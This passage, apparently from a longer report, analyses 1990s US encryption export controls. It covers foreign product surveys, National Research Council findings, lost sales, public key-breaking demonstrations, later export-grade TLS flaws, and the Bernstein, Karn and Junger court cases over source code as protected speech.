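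Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. Two of the five authors worked for the research division of Network Associates, which sold PGP. The sponsors stood to benefit from a high count, but the report listed the products and their makers, so a sceptical official could check them.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* during a later dispute, over whether governments should require makers of encryption to build in a way for the police to read messages. They collected about 600 products from suggestions by readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub, which brought the total to 865. Of these, 546 came from 54 foreign countries and 304 from the United States. They could not determine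 where the other 15 came from.

The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 does not mean that foreign encryption declined. Schneier and colleagues regarded both numbers as lower bounds and found that very few of the 1999 products were still in their own list. They suggested that there were fewer products because users anywhere could now download the same one. The survey's supplier totals also varied, from 587 (374 abroad) in its report to 619 (412 abroad) in the press release, *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries* (2016). In *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, Schneier (2016) acknowledged that the database was incomplete and contained errors.

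The 2016 report also claimed that the 1999 survey had shown that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. A count of foreign products cannot show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. There might have been more, since American code and expertise would have moved abroad freely, or fewer, since American companies would have taken more of the market. In findings that Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, an advisory panel to the Commerce Department, concluded in 1998 that the controls were pushing American firms into partnerships with foreign encryption suppliers and so building up skills abroad. Some of the 805 products may therefore have existed because of the controls.

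### How good were they, and who used them?

The best public evidence on the quality of foreign encryption came from a US government study of the international market. The White House ordered it in late 1994, after software companies complained that the controls hurt them and did nothing for national security. The Commerce Department and NSA finished the study in July 1995 and released a declassified version in January 1996. Commerce collected market information through 31 US embassies and sent a questionnaire to about 200 firms, but only 36 replied. NSA's codebreakers examined 28 foreign programs that the government had bought.

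According to the press release in FAS's *PRD/NSC 48*, a page on the Federation of American Scientists' website, some of the 28 programs were less secure than advertised. This is important support for the secrecy argument, because the Act allowed exporters to submit evidence such as a brochure advertising DES. But the release did not give a number, so "some" could mean two programs or twenty, and 28 is a small sample. The release also weakens the order's sweeping claim about disclosure, because ten months before Clinton signed the order, the government had published a general finding about the quality of foreign encryption without identifying any weak product.

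The two later surveys are much less informative about quality. Hoffman and colleagues said that foreign and American products were comparable on average and that the company laboratory had obtained some of the foreign ones, but they described no tests. Schneier and colleagues judged quality from marketing material and saw no reason to think foreign products were better or worse. They also pointed out that foreigners had designed two recent US cryptographic standards, which is good evidence of foreign talent but doesn't show that foreign programs were well written.

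Customers could rarely tell how strong a product's encryption was. The Commerce and NSA study found that they sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that seemed weaker but weren't. In such a case, an American company could lose a sale because of the export control, while NSA could still read the customer's messages.

The study found that foreign products were used more in some parts of the market than in others. Reinsch reported that American companies had few serious foreign rivals in general-purpose software. In products bought specifically for security, they faced competition from countries such as Britain, Germany and Israel, and local firms often held much of their home market. By April 1999 the Israeli company Check Point had more than 30,000 registered customers for its network-security products, some of which offered 168-bit Triple DES. Check Point's customer base is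 better evidence of actual use than a long list of obscure programs would be.

A product count gives every entry the same weight. The 2016 list has one entry for OpenSSL, which much of the web relied on, and one for ArduinoSpritzCipher, a free code library that was Algeria's only entry. The Commerce Department's advisory panel warned in 1998 that simply counting foreign programs did not accurately measure the impact of the controls.

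For software, the number of products has little bearing on the Act's requirement of "sufficient quantity" either. Anyone can copy a free program without limit, so one good program could supply the whole world. The number matters more for enforcement, because the United States would have had to persuade many governments to stop the supply. A bank or terrorist group looking for strong encryption needed only one sound product. A company that used whatever came with its browser would still get 40-bit keys, however many foreign alternatives the surveys found.

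## What did the controls delay, and what did they cost?

The evidence suggests that US export controls slowed the ordinary use of encryption, although nobody can say by how much, and that they did very little against major foreign governments. Intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption and did not expect to prevent it. Critics often call the controls a simple failure because foreigners could get PGP and other strong products anyway, but controls can still cause delay if most people never obtain the products that get through.

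### Ordinary users and default settings

Users can generally change a product's default settings, but many never do, as the National Research Council pointed out in 1996. At the time, Netscape sold its 128-bit browser in a box and offered the 40-bit version over the internet, because foreigners could download it. Downloading was much easier than buying a box, and the weaker version was more widely used even among Americans. Microsoft was shipping Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could swap in a stronger one, but the council expected that many would not.

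PGP, Zimmermann's encryption program, offered far better protection but took more effort to use. In the National Research Council's reading, officials worried about how many people might use it, because 20 million copies of a good encryption program abroad might threaten national security, while two copies could not plausibly do so.

At NSA's estimate of ten minutes per 40-bit key, one supercomputer could have opened 144 export-grade messages a day, enough to be useful against a known target but far too few for sifting through everyone's traffic. Purpose-built hardware would have been much faster. Denning cites a 1996 estimate by seven cryptographers that a $10 million machine made of custom chips could find a 56-bit key in six minutes. The same machine would need about five thousandths of a second for a 40-bit key. It is not publicly known whether NSA had anything like it.

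But most traffic had no encryption at all. Denning reports that in December 1996 only 10 per cent of some 650,000 public websites offered SSL. The US Chamber of Commerce surveyed 1,600 business users and estimated that 17 per cent of companies had used encryption for confidentiality in 1995. The short keys that the controls imposed may therefore have mattered less than the features that companies left out. In a press release on their market study, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, the Commerce Department and NSA conceded that the controls may have discouraged American producers from improving the security of general-purpose software. According to the National Research Council, small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

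The National Research Council thought that indifference to security and the export controls were probably both to blame for how little people used encryption. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where anyone could lawfully use it, which might mean that people did not care about security. But American use is a poor test of that, because the controls had weakened the products sold there too.

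The council still concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide and had clearly limited foreign sales of American encryption products. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and their few foreign rivals in general-purpose software had not filled the gap. This argument is persuasive because it accounts for the foreign products that critics had counted. Most of those were separate security programs, which are less convenient than a built-in feature, and corporate customers were reluctant to rely on free software without an established vendor behind it.

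### Governments and other determined adversaries

The controls could not affect countries that wrote their own encryption, as major powers tended to do. The National Research Council reported that some foreign targets of US intelligence already used encryption that was in practice unbreakable. Large corporations could also afford to write their own. Smaller companies and poorer governments were more likely to buy a product, so the controls had a better chance of affecting them.

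Those buyers could turn to foreign suppliers, but they did not always get good protection. The council read brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found a British program that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli product that let the user set the minimum key length to zero. A Danish product used DES but restricted the characters in the key so much that many users would get less than 40 bits of protection. The council regarded these findings as a minimum, since manufacturers don't advertise their mistakes.

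American software was not necessarily better. The council cites a magazine reviewer, a competent programmer with no training in cryptography, who opened "protected" files from four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours. Such flaws may well have helped NSA, but the export controls did little to cause them.

Officials could reply that they never relied on a single barrier. For example, an adversary who had to type in a program from a printed book might make errors that someone with a diskette would avoid. The council accepted that this argument had some logic. But retyping would have hindered an amateur more than a foreign intelligence service, which had the resources to find and correct the errors.

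Many criminals were amateurs in this sense. Denning reports that the FBI's computer-analysis team encountered encryption in 2 per cent of its 350 cases in 1994 and in 5 to 6 per cent of 500 cases in 1996. The number of cases with encryption roughly quadrupled, but only to between 25 and 30. Strong encryption was legal throughout the United States, so most suspects presumably did without it because they lacked interest or knowledge.

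### The government's view of the market

The controls were probably most useful for monitoring the industry. American firms needed licences, so they were more willing than foreign firms to hand over source code. Without it, analysts must work backwards from the finished program, which is much harder.

The process also changed products before anyone filed an application. Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications, often within weeks. Companies replied that they had spent much longer negotiating changes with NSA before applying, or had dropped a product after hearing informally that it would not be approved. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that NSA had considerable influence over American encryption.

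This influence depended on American firms keeping their market share. If the controls drove customers to German or Israeli suppliers, NSA would know less about the encryption those customers used and would have no say in its design. The council warned that strict controls might eventually leave the United States with less control than moderate ones would.

Officials also had limited knowledge of the harm the controls did. Several companies would criticise the system only in confidence, because they feared complaints might count against their next licence application. NSA described its relations with the industry as fairly harmonious.

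### What the National Research Council recommended

In 1996, a National Research Council committee concluded that the government should relax the controls progressively but not abolish them. Of its 16 members, 13 held security clearances and could see classified evidence. The committee thought controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. It also thought widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It expected the remaining controls to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adapt, and to let the government see the effects of each relaxation before going further.

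The council's main practical proposal was to make products with 56-bit DES easy to export. Manufacturers would have to prevent users from applying DES repeatedly for extra strength, and would give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a confidentiality agreement. The permitted strength would rise as computers improved. The council also opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption within the United States.

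Part of the council's reasoning was that foreign customers who distrusted 40-bit keys would probably accept DES, and that for intelligence purposes NSA would be better off if they bought American products with DES than foreign products with stronger encryption. The proposal gave up some of the delay so that NSA could still see what encryption the market was using.

The council expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another ten years, because only very determined and well-funded organisations would be able to search all its keys. That forecast proved wrong after about two years.

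### Breaking the keys in public

From 1995, programmers set out to show how weak the permitted keys were. In January 1997 RSA Data Security began offering prizes of $1,000 for breaking a 40-bit key, $5,000 for a 48-bit key and $10,000 for a 56-bit key. The table lists the 40-bit breaks already described alongside the later ones.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
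| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez | About 120 workstations and a few larger computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | A student at MIT | One graphics computer worth $83,000 | 8 days |
| Early 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg | 250 computers | 3.5 hours |
| Early 1997 | 48 bits | Germano Caronni, a student in Zurich | More than 3,500 computers on the internet | 13 days |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers led by Rocke Verser, an American programmer | Tens of thousands of computers on the internet | 96 days |
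| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group | A purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The foundation and the volunteer network distributed.net | The same machine and nearly 100,000 computers | 22 hours |

The 1998 result did the most to discredit DES. An attacker would struggle to recruit thousands of volunteers to steal a company's secrets, but anyone who owned a machine like the foundation's could use it privately on one message after another. The machine could try every key in about nine days. A small non-profit group had built it for less than many companies spent on an office network, so a foreign intelligence service or a large criminal organisation could plainly do the same.

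The demonstrations also made it harder for the controls to delay strong encryption, because weak encryption holds it back only while customers are satisfied with the weak version. The National Research Council observed in 1996 that the first 40-bit breaks had already convinced many people that such keys were inadequate. Corporate buyers judged the export version of a product against the domestic one and saw it as defective. The council thought this somewhat unfair, since even 40-bit encryption, if widely used, would have made information considerably safer than no encryption did.

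### Lost sales

Everyone agreed that American companies lost some business, but estimates of how much varied widely. The National Research Council collected the best-known figures, which came from trade groups whose members wanted the controls relaxed.

| Estimate | Who produced or presented it | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million | The Software Publishers Association, citing a National Computer Security Association survey | Known losses in 1993 |
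| $6–9 billion | The Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue "at risk" because firms could not sell DES or similar encryption worldwide |
| $3–6 billion a year | The Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Potential revenue at risk in 2000 from encryption products |
| $30–60 billion | The Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Potential revenue at risk from the computer systems sold with them |

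Only the first figure is an estimate of actual losses. The others measure sales that companies might have lost, a much larger category. The council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year for that market, and American firms could have lost less than that.

Lost sales were hard to estimate, partly because it was unclear what counted as one. A foreign customer who bought from a Swiss company might have wanted stronger encryption or might have preferred the price. Some customers never asked American firms to bid because they expected licensing delays, so those firms didn't know they had lost anything. When encryption was built into a larger product, it was also unclear how much of the sale to count. If a customer rejected a $10 million computer system because of a weak encryption feature, the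 loss was arguably the whole $10 million, though the feature was worth very little.

The Software Publishers Association described a company that had lost a third of its revenue because the controls kept it from selling DES-based encryption to a foreign firm. In another case, a US bank wanted encryption for a branch in China. Because encryption was on the munitions list, the State Department treated the export as it would have treated weapons and delayed it over China's human rights record. The contract went to a Swiss supplier.

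The clearest example of lasting harm is Brokat, a German company that hardly existed in 1994. It offered European banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998, according to the advisory panel whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, it had half the European market for internet banking software and 250 employees, some of them in a new American branch. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The controls had given Brokat a way into the market, and it then sold its customers other products, so an estimate of lost encryption sales would miss most of Brokat's gains.

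### Weaker security for users

The controls also harmed users who went without good encryption, including Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want the expense of making separate versions for the United States and for export, so the administration could influence the domestic market through the export rules. The FBI acknowledged to the National Research Council that export controls might well have slowed the sale of encryption products within the United States.

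The controls sometimes harmed security features that the government did not want to restrict. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of users on a network, could also encrypt their data, though only a small part of its code did so. To comply with the export rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code, including the code that the identity checks relied on. One company told the council that it had dropped every cryptographic feature from a product, including identity checks that it could probably have exported easily.

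American businesses abroad were exposed too. One multinational reported a break-in at a customer-support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption could have protected the computer files, but the office belonged to a Chinese company, so it did not easily qualify for the licences that US-controlled firms usually received.

Nobody has put a credible figure on this kind of harm. According to a 1995 US counterintelligence report, foreign economic espionage could cost American companies billions of dollars a year, but the report lacked a way to measure the total. Encryption would not have prevented many of those losses, since it does not stop a dishonest employee from copying a document. Even so, the council thought the value of business secrets outweighed every other item in the debate. If the council was right, the public argument over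 lost software sales focused on one of the smaller costs.

### Weak modes that outlived the rules

SSL and its successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), let a browser and a website negotiate which encryption to use. In the 1990s the designers had to include export-grade options so that American products could communicate lawfully with foreign ones. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys for the same strength, and the rules also limited them to 512 bits in easily exported software. The weak options stayed in the software after the government relaxed the rules. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that many website operators kept them for compatibility with old programs.

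Modern browsers did not ask for export-grade encryption, so the old options seemed harmless. In March 2015 researchers in Paris announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker who could intercept a connection force a browser to accept export-grade encryption anyway. It affected many browsers, including Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome. Adrian (2016) calculated in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that by then, breaking a website's 512-bit key cost about $100.

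That May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a similar flaw in how TLS used the Diffie-Hellman method for agreeing on a key. FREAK came from programming errors in particular browsers, but Logjam was a fault in the design of TLS itself and affected every modern browser. A further flaw, DROWN, followed in March 2016 and involved a 1995 version of SSL that many servers still supported.

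The researchers scanned the internet to see how many servers were at risk. The table gives their results for all websites with a certificate that browsers trust and for the million most popular sites.

| Flaw | Announced | Share of trusted websites at risk | Share of the top million at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 22% | 25% |

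The scan results are somewhat uncertain. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* puts the share of trusted websites vulnerable to Logjam at 3.4 per cent in one part of the paper and 4.9 per cent in another. Nearly 15 per cent of the mail servers that offered encrypted delivery were also vulnerable.

These figures are shares of servers that would accept weak encryption, and they do not show how many people were attacked. An attacker also had to be able to intercept the victim's connection, and FREAK worked only if the victim had a faulty browser.

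The figure for FREAK was high because most of the affected sites appeared to use content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other organisations, according to Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015). The share fell quickly once those few companies changed their settings. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that it dropped from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent within a week, although the sites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still on their list of affected sites. A year later the share was 1.8 per cent. By then about 1 per cent of servers still supported the weak option behind Logjam, Adrian told Threatpost, a security news site.

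The export controls were only partly to blame for FREAK. Adrian argues that it would never have existed if the government had lifted the rules before Netscape's engineers drafted version 3 of SSL in the mid-1990s. That seems right, since nobody would have built in a deliberately weak option without a legal reason. But others later had chances to remove the option and neglected them. The internet's standards body put export-grade options into TLS in 1999, when the government was already giving up the controls, and website operators left them switched on for another 15 years, long after the intelligence benefit had gone. The speed of the repair in 2015 suggests that most operators could have made it at any time.

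### How fast would encryption have spread without the controls?

To measure the delay, we would need to know what would have happened if American companies had been free to export strong encryption from the start. No country is a good comparison. The export rules weakened products even in the United States. Other major producers of encryption had their own export controls, and their citizens used much the same American software as everyone else.

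We also can't simply extend the trend from before the controls ended, because communications technologies often spread slowly for years and then very quickly, as the National Research Council noted. Each new user makes them more valuable to the rest. Fax machines and the internet had both spread this way. Analysts had predicted a surge in demand for encryption for years without seeing one. If people came to want encryption because of online shopping and banking, the controls may have delayed little before the late 1990s, since few people would have used it anyway. But if built-in encryption would have created its own demand, as the council thought possible, the controls may have held back the surge. They also impeded the common standards that would have let different companies' products work together.

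The public evidence is consistent with a delay of a few months or of several years. The benefits are just as uncertain. Only the intelligence agencies know which messages they read because a target was using a 40-bit browser or no encryption, and how useful those messages were.

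## What did Bernstein v. Department of Justice decide?

In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the export rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The ruling never took effect because the government asked for a rehearing and the court withdrew the opinion that September. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the First Amendment question. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning about code as speech, but no court has to follow it.

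### Snuffle and the State Department

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he noticed that the arms regulations controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short, fixed-size output from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. Programmers use them to detect errors and sign documents, and many were already public. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because anyone could build an encryption program around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to prove it.

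If you feed a secret key and some changing input into a good hash function, the results look random to anyone without the key. A program can use those results to scramble a message. Snuffle did this one character at a time, so two people could use it for a live conversation. The source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until somebody added one and compiled the code (translated it into a form that a computer can run).

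In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an academic paper about Snuffle and two files of source code, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. The department replied in August that Snuffle was a munition because it was a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm" and not part of a finished product, according to Patel (1997) in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a later ruling in the case. In July 1993 Bernstein submitted five separate requests, and the department answered them with a single determination that required a licence for the paper, the code and a set of English instructions that restated the code almost line by line.

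Bernstein sued the State Department, NSA and other agencies in February 1995, with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The arms rules forbade his lawyers to distribute Snuffle, so the judge sealed the exhibits to his complaint. That June, the State Department announced that the paper had not needed a licence after all, though the code and the instructions did.

The lawyers also produced government memos that they had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to EFF's list of the court filings, the Justice Department's legal office warned in a letter that the arms rules reached too far into protected speech. A memo prepared for the State Department's legal adviser recommended that the department narrow the rules itself rather than leave the job to the courts.

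### The district court rulings

In April 1996, Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in San Francisco, refused the government's request to dismiss the case. She held that source code was speech for First Amendment purposes, which no court had held before, according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, an entry in a database of civil-rights cases.

In December 1996 Patel (1996), also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, ruled that the arms rules imposed an unlawful prior restraint on encryption software. A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before it is published. US courts presume such bars unconstitutional and tolerate them less readily than punishment afterwards. But three weeks before the ruling, President Clinton had signed the order moving commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, so the arms rules were about to stop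 applying to it. Bernstein had to add the Commerce Department to his lawsuit and challenge its rules.

Bernstein had meanwhile taken a post at the University of Illinois at Chicago and wanted to teach a course on cryptography. In January 1997 the Commerce Department agreed not to penalise him for teaching it that spring, for giving his students source code, or for running a website that only computers on the campus network could reach. In March the two sides amended the agreement because it had left out one of the university's dormitory networks.

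Patel ruled against the Commerce Department's rules in August 1997. She found that they treated encryption software worse than other software, for example by denying it the usual exception for published material. She barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program.

The government appealed, and on 9 September Patel suspended most of her order during the appeal. She still allowed Bernstein to post Snuffle and its updates, but no other programs. Two weeks later the appeals court suspended that permission too, without giving a reason, so Bernstein still could not lawfully post his four pages of code online despite having won three rulings in a row.

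### Judge Fletcher's reasoning

The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where three judges normally hear a case. Bernstein's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Association of Manufacturers, and Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of public-key encryption. The judges heard the case in December 1997 and took 17 months to decide it. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999) contains an opinion from each judge, with Judge Betty Fletcher writing for the majority.

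Fletcher first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the rules at all, since he had never applied for a licence and been refused one. In a "facial" challenge, a person asks the court to strike down a rule for everybody, whatever the facts of their own case. The Supreme Court had allowed such a challenge in 1988 against a city that required permits for newspaper racks on its streets. Under that precedent, Bernstein had to show that the export rules gave officials substantial power to suppress speech they disliked, and that the rules were connected closely enough with expression to create a real danger of censorship.

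The first requirement was easy to meet, because Commerce officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with US national security or foreign policy interests, and they had no more specific guidance. Fletcher compared this to the newspaper-rack case, in which the mayor could refuse a permit by saying it was not in the public interest. The government promised that its officials would not discriminate against particular ideas. Fletcher replied that the promise did not matter, because people who need an official's permission will censor themselves even if the official never abuses the power. She cited companies' statements to the National Research Council that they had reason not to criticise the export system in public.

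The second requirement depended on whether source code is expression. Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers and programmers that they use code to explain their ideas to each other. Code states every step exactly, including details that plain English leaves out and on which the security of an encryption method may depend, and a reader can compile it to test whether the method works. She concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. In her view, it did not matter that Bernstein was free to describe Snuffle in prose. She observed that Adam Smith wrote about economics without equations or graphs, but that this would not entitle officials to review economics papers that contain them.

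The government did not seriously deny that cryptographers express ideas in code. It argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user, and that the rules concerned only this function. Fletcher replied that source code does not run a computer directly, because a person must compile it first, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes the protection that expression would otherwise have. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, which would hardly give the government the power to license speech.

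Her second reply is stronger because the first depends on the programming language, as the Justice Department pointed out in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief in a similar case. Programs in languages such as BASIC and Perl usually run straight from the source code, which another program translates one instruction at a time. Even when a program needs compiling, as Bernstein's Snuffle did because he wrote it in C, this takes only a keystroke and a few seconds. If protection depended on the need to compile, a programmer could lose it by choosing a different language.

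The government also argued that the export rules were a general law that happened to affect some speech, like a building code that applies to a newspaper's printing plant. Fletcher disagreed because a city has few chances to use building permits against a newspaper, while the export rules regularly put scientists' writing before officials. It also didn't matter that the rules covered only exports, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak. Posting code on the internet counted as an export, so the rules also restricted what he could tell other Americans.

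### The safeguards a licensing scheme needs

A licensing scheme for speech can still be lawful if it limits officials tightly enough. The Supreme Court set out three safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The Commerce rules lacked the first two, so the panel did not have to decide whether the third applied.

| Safeguard | What the encryption rules provided |
|---|---|
| A decision within a short, fixed period | Officials had 90 days, but there was no limit once they referred an application to the President. They had to decide internal appeals "within a reasonable time" |
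| Prompt review by a court | None |
| The censor must go to court and prove its case | The exporter had to apply for permission |

Both failures came from how the government wrote the rules, so it could in principle have fixed them. It could have set a firm deadline and let applicants appeal to a judge. Fletcher doubted that judicial review alone would have helped much, because a judge cannot easily tell whether an official has misapplied a standard as loose as "foreign policy interests". The government would also have needed to tell officials, and therefore exporters, what kinds of code it would refuse and why.

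The rules might also have survived if the government had shown that publication would directly and immediately endanger the country, since courts may allow a prior restraint in that case. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, two Supreme Court justices described the necessary harm as "direct, immediate, and irreparable". The government did not argue that Snuffle came close to meeting that standard. This was realistic, because officials feared a gradual loss of intelligence, and nobody could have traced a disaster to one student's program.

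### How far the ruling went

Fletcher called her holding narrow, and it covered only source code as cryptographers use it. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She expressed no view on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, because Snuffle contained none and neither side had offered evidence about it. She also did not decide whether the rules targeted the content of speech. If she had found that they did, they would have had to pass the strictest constitutional test.

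Fletcher's reasoning covered only source code, but her judgment upheld Patel's whole order. That order had also declared the rules invalid for encryption devices and finished programs, so far as they applied to Bernstein's publishing. The government asked the panel to limit the order to source code. Fletcher accepted that Patel might have gone too far, but the rules used the same definitions for everything they covered, and she said the court could not rewrite them line by line, which the government would have had to do itself.

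She made some of the opinion's most ambitious claims in remarks that were not part of the holding, and so would not have been binding even if the opinion had stood. She thought the government was restricting speech at the core of what the First Amendment protects, to the extent that it was trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas and not merely of encryption products. She also thought restrictions on encryption might infringe the privacy of ordinary people who needed it to protect their e-mail and credit-card numbers.

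Judge Myron Bright gave Fletcher a majority with a four-sentence concurrence. He joined her because source code is a means of communication between programmers, but he also agreed with the dissent that code has a function the First Amendment does not protect. He suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case. Fletcher was therefore the only one of the three judges who fully rejected the government's view of code.

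### Judge Nelson's dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson agreed that academics such as Bernstein sometimes use source code to express ideas, but he thought this was the exception. In his view, most people who obtain encryption software want to keep their messages secret. They have no interest in discussing the code, and few of them could understand it. Nelson saw code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and he considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech.

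He also argued that the government had aimed the rules at this function, since they covered hardware as well as software and let scholars publish printed articles containing source code. Nelson therefore concluded that Bernstein could not challenge the rules on everyone's behalf, but could still argue that they were unconstitutional as applied to him. He would have sent the case back for Patel to consider that claim.

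On that approach, Bernstein might have won the right to publish Snuffle while the rules stayed in force for everyone else. Other scientists with similar complaints would each have had to sue separately. Bernstein's lawsuit had already lasted four years, and most people would presumably have given up or kept quiet, which is what facial challenges exist to prevent.

Nelson was probably right that most people who downloaded PGP wanted to encrypt their e-mail. But the government had given the court no evidence of this, and Fletcher complained that Nelson's conclusion had no support in the record. Nelson's point about print is less convincing. By 1999 volunteers had twice turned printed source code into working copies of PGP, so a government that cared only about function had good reason to control the books too, and it had reserved the right to do so.

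The judges also differed in whose use of source code they considered. Fletcher looked at programmers, who write and discuss it, and Nelson looked at the average recipient. The same file can be a scientific text to one person and a tool to another, and neither judge offered a way to determine which use should count.

### Why the opinion is not binding

An appeals court's decision takes effect only when the court issues a formal order called a mandate. The Bureau of Export Administration said after the ruling that the export rules remained "in full effect". The court would not issue the mandate for at least 45 days, or until it had dealt with any request for a rehearing. Patel's order remained suspended until then, so anyone who wanted to post encryption software on the internet still had to comply with the rules.

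The government asked for a rehearing in June. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case en banc, meaning before a larger panel of 11 judges. The two-sentence order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew the May opinion without giving reasons. The court had not found Fletcher wrong, but it had removed her opinion as a precedent before anyone could rely on it.

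The rehearing never took place. The court had scheduled argument for March 2000, but on 14 January the Commerce Department issued new rules that let people publish most encryption source code without a licence. Bernstein's lawyer Cindy Cohn told the case's mailing list on 26 January that the larger panel had sent the case back to the original three judges because of the change (Cohn 2000, *Bernstein case remanded to panel*). The three judges asked both sides what should happen next. In March, according to EFF, both replied that the case should return to Patel's court, and on 11 April the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal and sent it there.

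The case was not settled, although some accounts say it was. The two sides made minor agreements, including the one about Bernstein's class and another in June 1996 that dropped his claims against officials personally, but the lawsuit continued. Bernstein objected that the new rules still required people to notify the government when they posted source code online, though not when they printed it, and he filed a new complaint in January 2002.

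At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, told Patel that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules. For instance, they did not want researchers at a conference to send an e-mail every time they changed an algorithm. In 2003 Patel relied on these assurances and ruled for the government without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Since nobody was threatening to prosecute Bernstein, he had no injury for a court to remedy and so lacked standing. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quoted her as saying that he could come back if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement", and he promised to do so.

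Clearinghouse accordingly lists the government as the winner and the relief granted as "none". That accurately records the judgment, although by then Bernstein could publish Snuffle and the rules he had first sued over were gone. EFF's page ends its case summary with the May 1999 victory and omits the opinion's withdrawal, which may partly explain why people often cite the opinion as if it were law. Patel's 1996 and 1997 rulings do not bind other judges either, because they are a district judge's decisions.

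### Karn and the diskette

Two other lawsuits tested the same rules, and federal courts reached different results in the three cases. The Congressional Research Service observed that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw the code and its export as essentially expressive or functional.

Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, set out to show that the government treated source code differently in print and on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported, and within three weeks it cleared the book. Karn then asked about a diskette that, he said, contained the source code printed in the book's appendix. In May the department classified the diskette as a munition, and a senior official upheld the decision a year later.

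Karn sued and lost. In March 1996 Charles Richey, a federal district judge in Washington, rejected his First Amendment claim. Richey also held that the Arms Export Control Act barred the courts from reviewing Karn's other complaint, that treating the book and the diskette differently was irrational. Three weeks later, Patel first held that source code was speech.

The transfer to the Commerce Department also affected this case, because the Commerce rules rested on a different statute, which did not bar judicial review in the same way. In January 1997 the appeals court therefore told the district court to reconsider Karn's claim of irrationality. It did not rule on the First Amendment question, saying that judges should avoid constitutional questions if they can resolve a case on other grounds. Karn submitted the diskette to the Commerce Department that July, and a month later the department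 decided that it still needed a licence.

The government defended this result on practical grounds. A person with the diskette could have a working program in seconds without understanding any of it, whereas a reader of the book had to type in the code first. This argument amounts to conceding that the only difference between a lawful export and an unlawful one was some typing. The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* also argued that judges should not second-guess which products threatened national security.

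### Junger and the musical score

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. He had already given a statement in Bernstein's case, saying that he had held back some of his work for fear of the arms rules. The government told him that he could export his textbook without a licence but would need one for the software.

In 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him. Gwin called encryption source code "inherently functional" and saw no difference between encryption software and hardware that does the same job. He accepted that people occasionally export code to communicate ideas, but thought that in the great majority of cases they export it to transfer a capability. Nelson quoted this reasoning at length in his dissent the following year.

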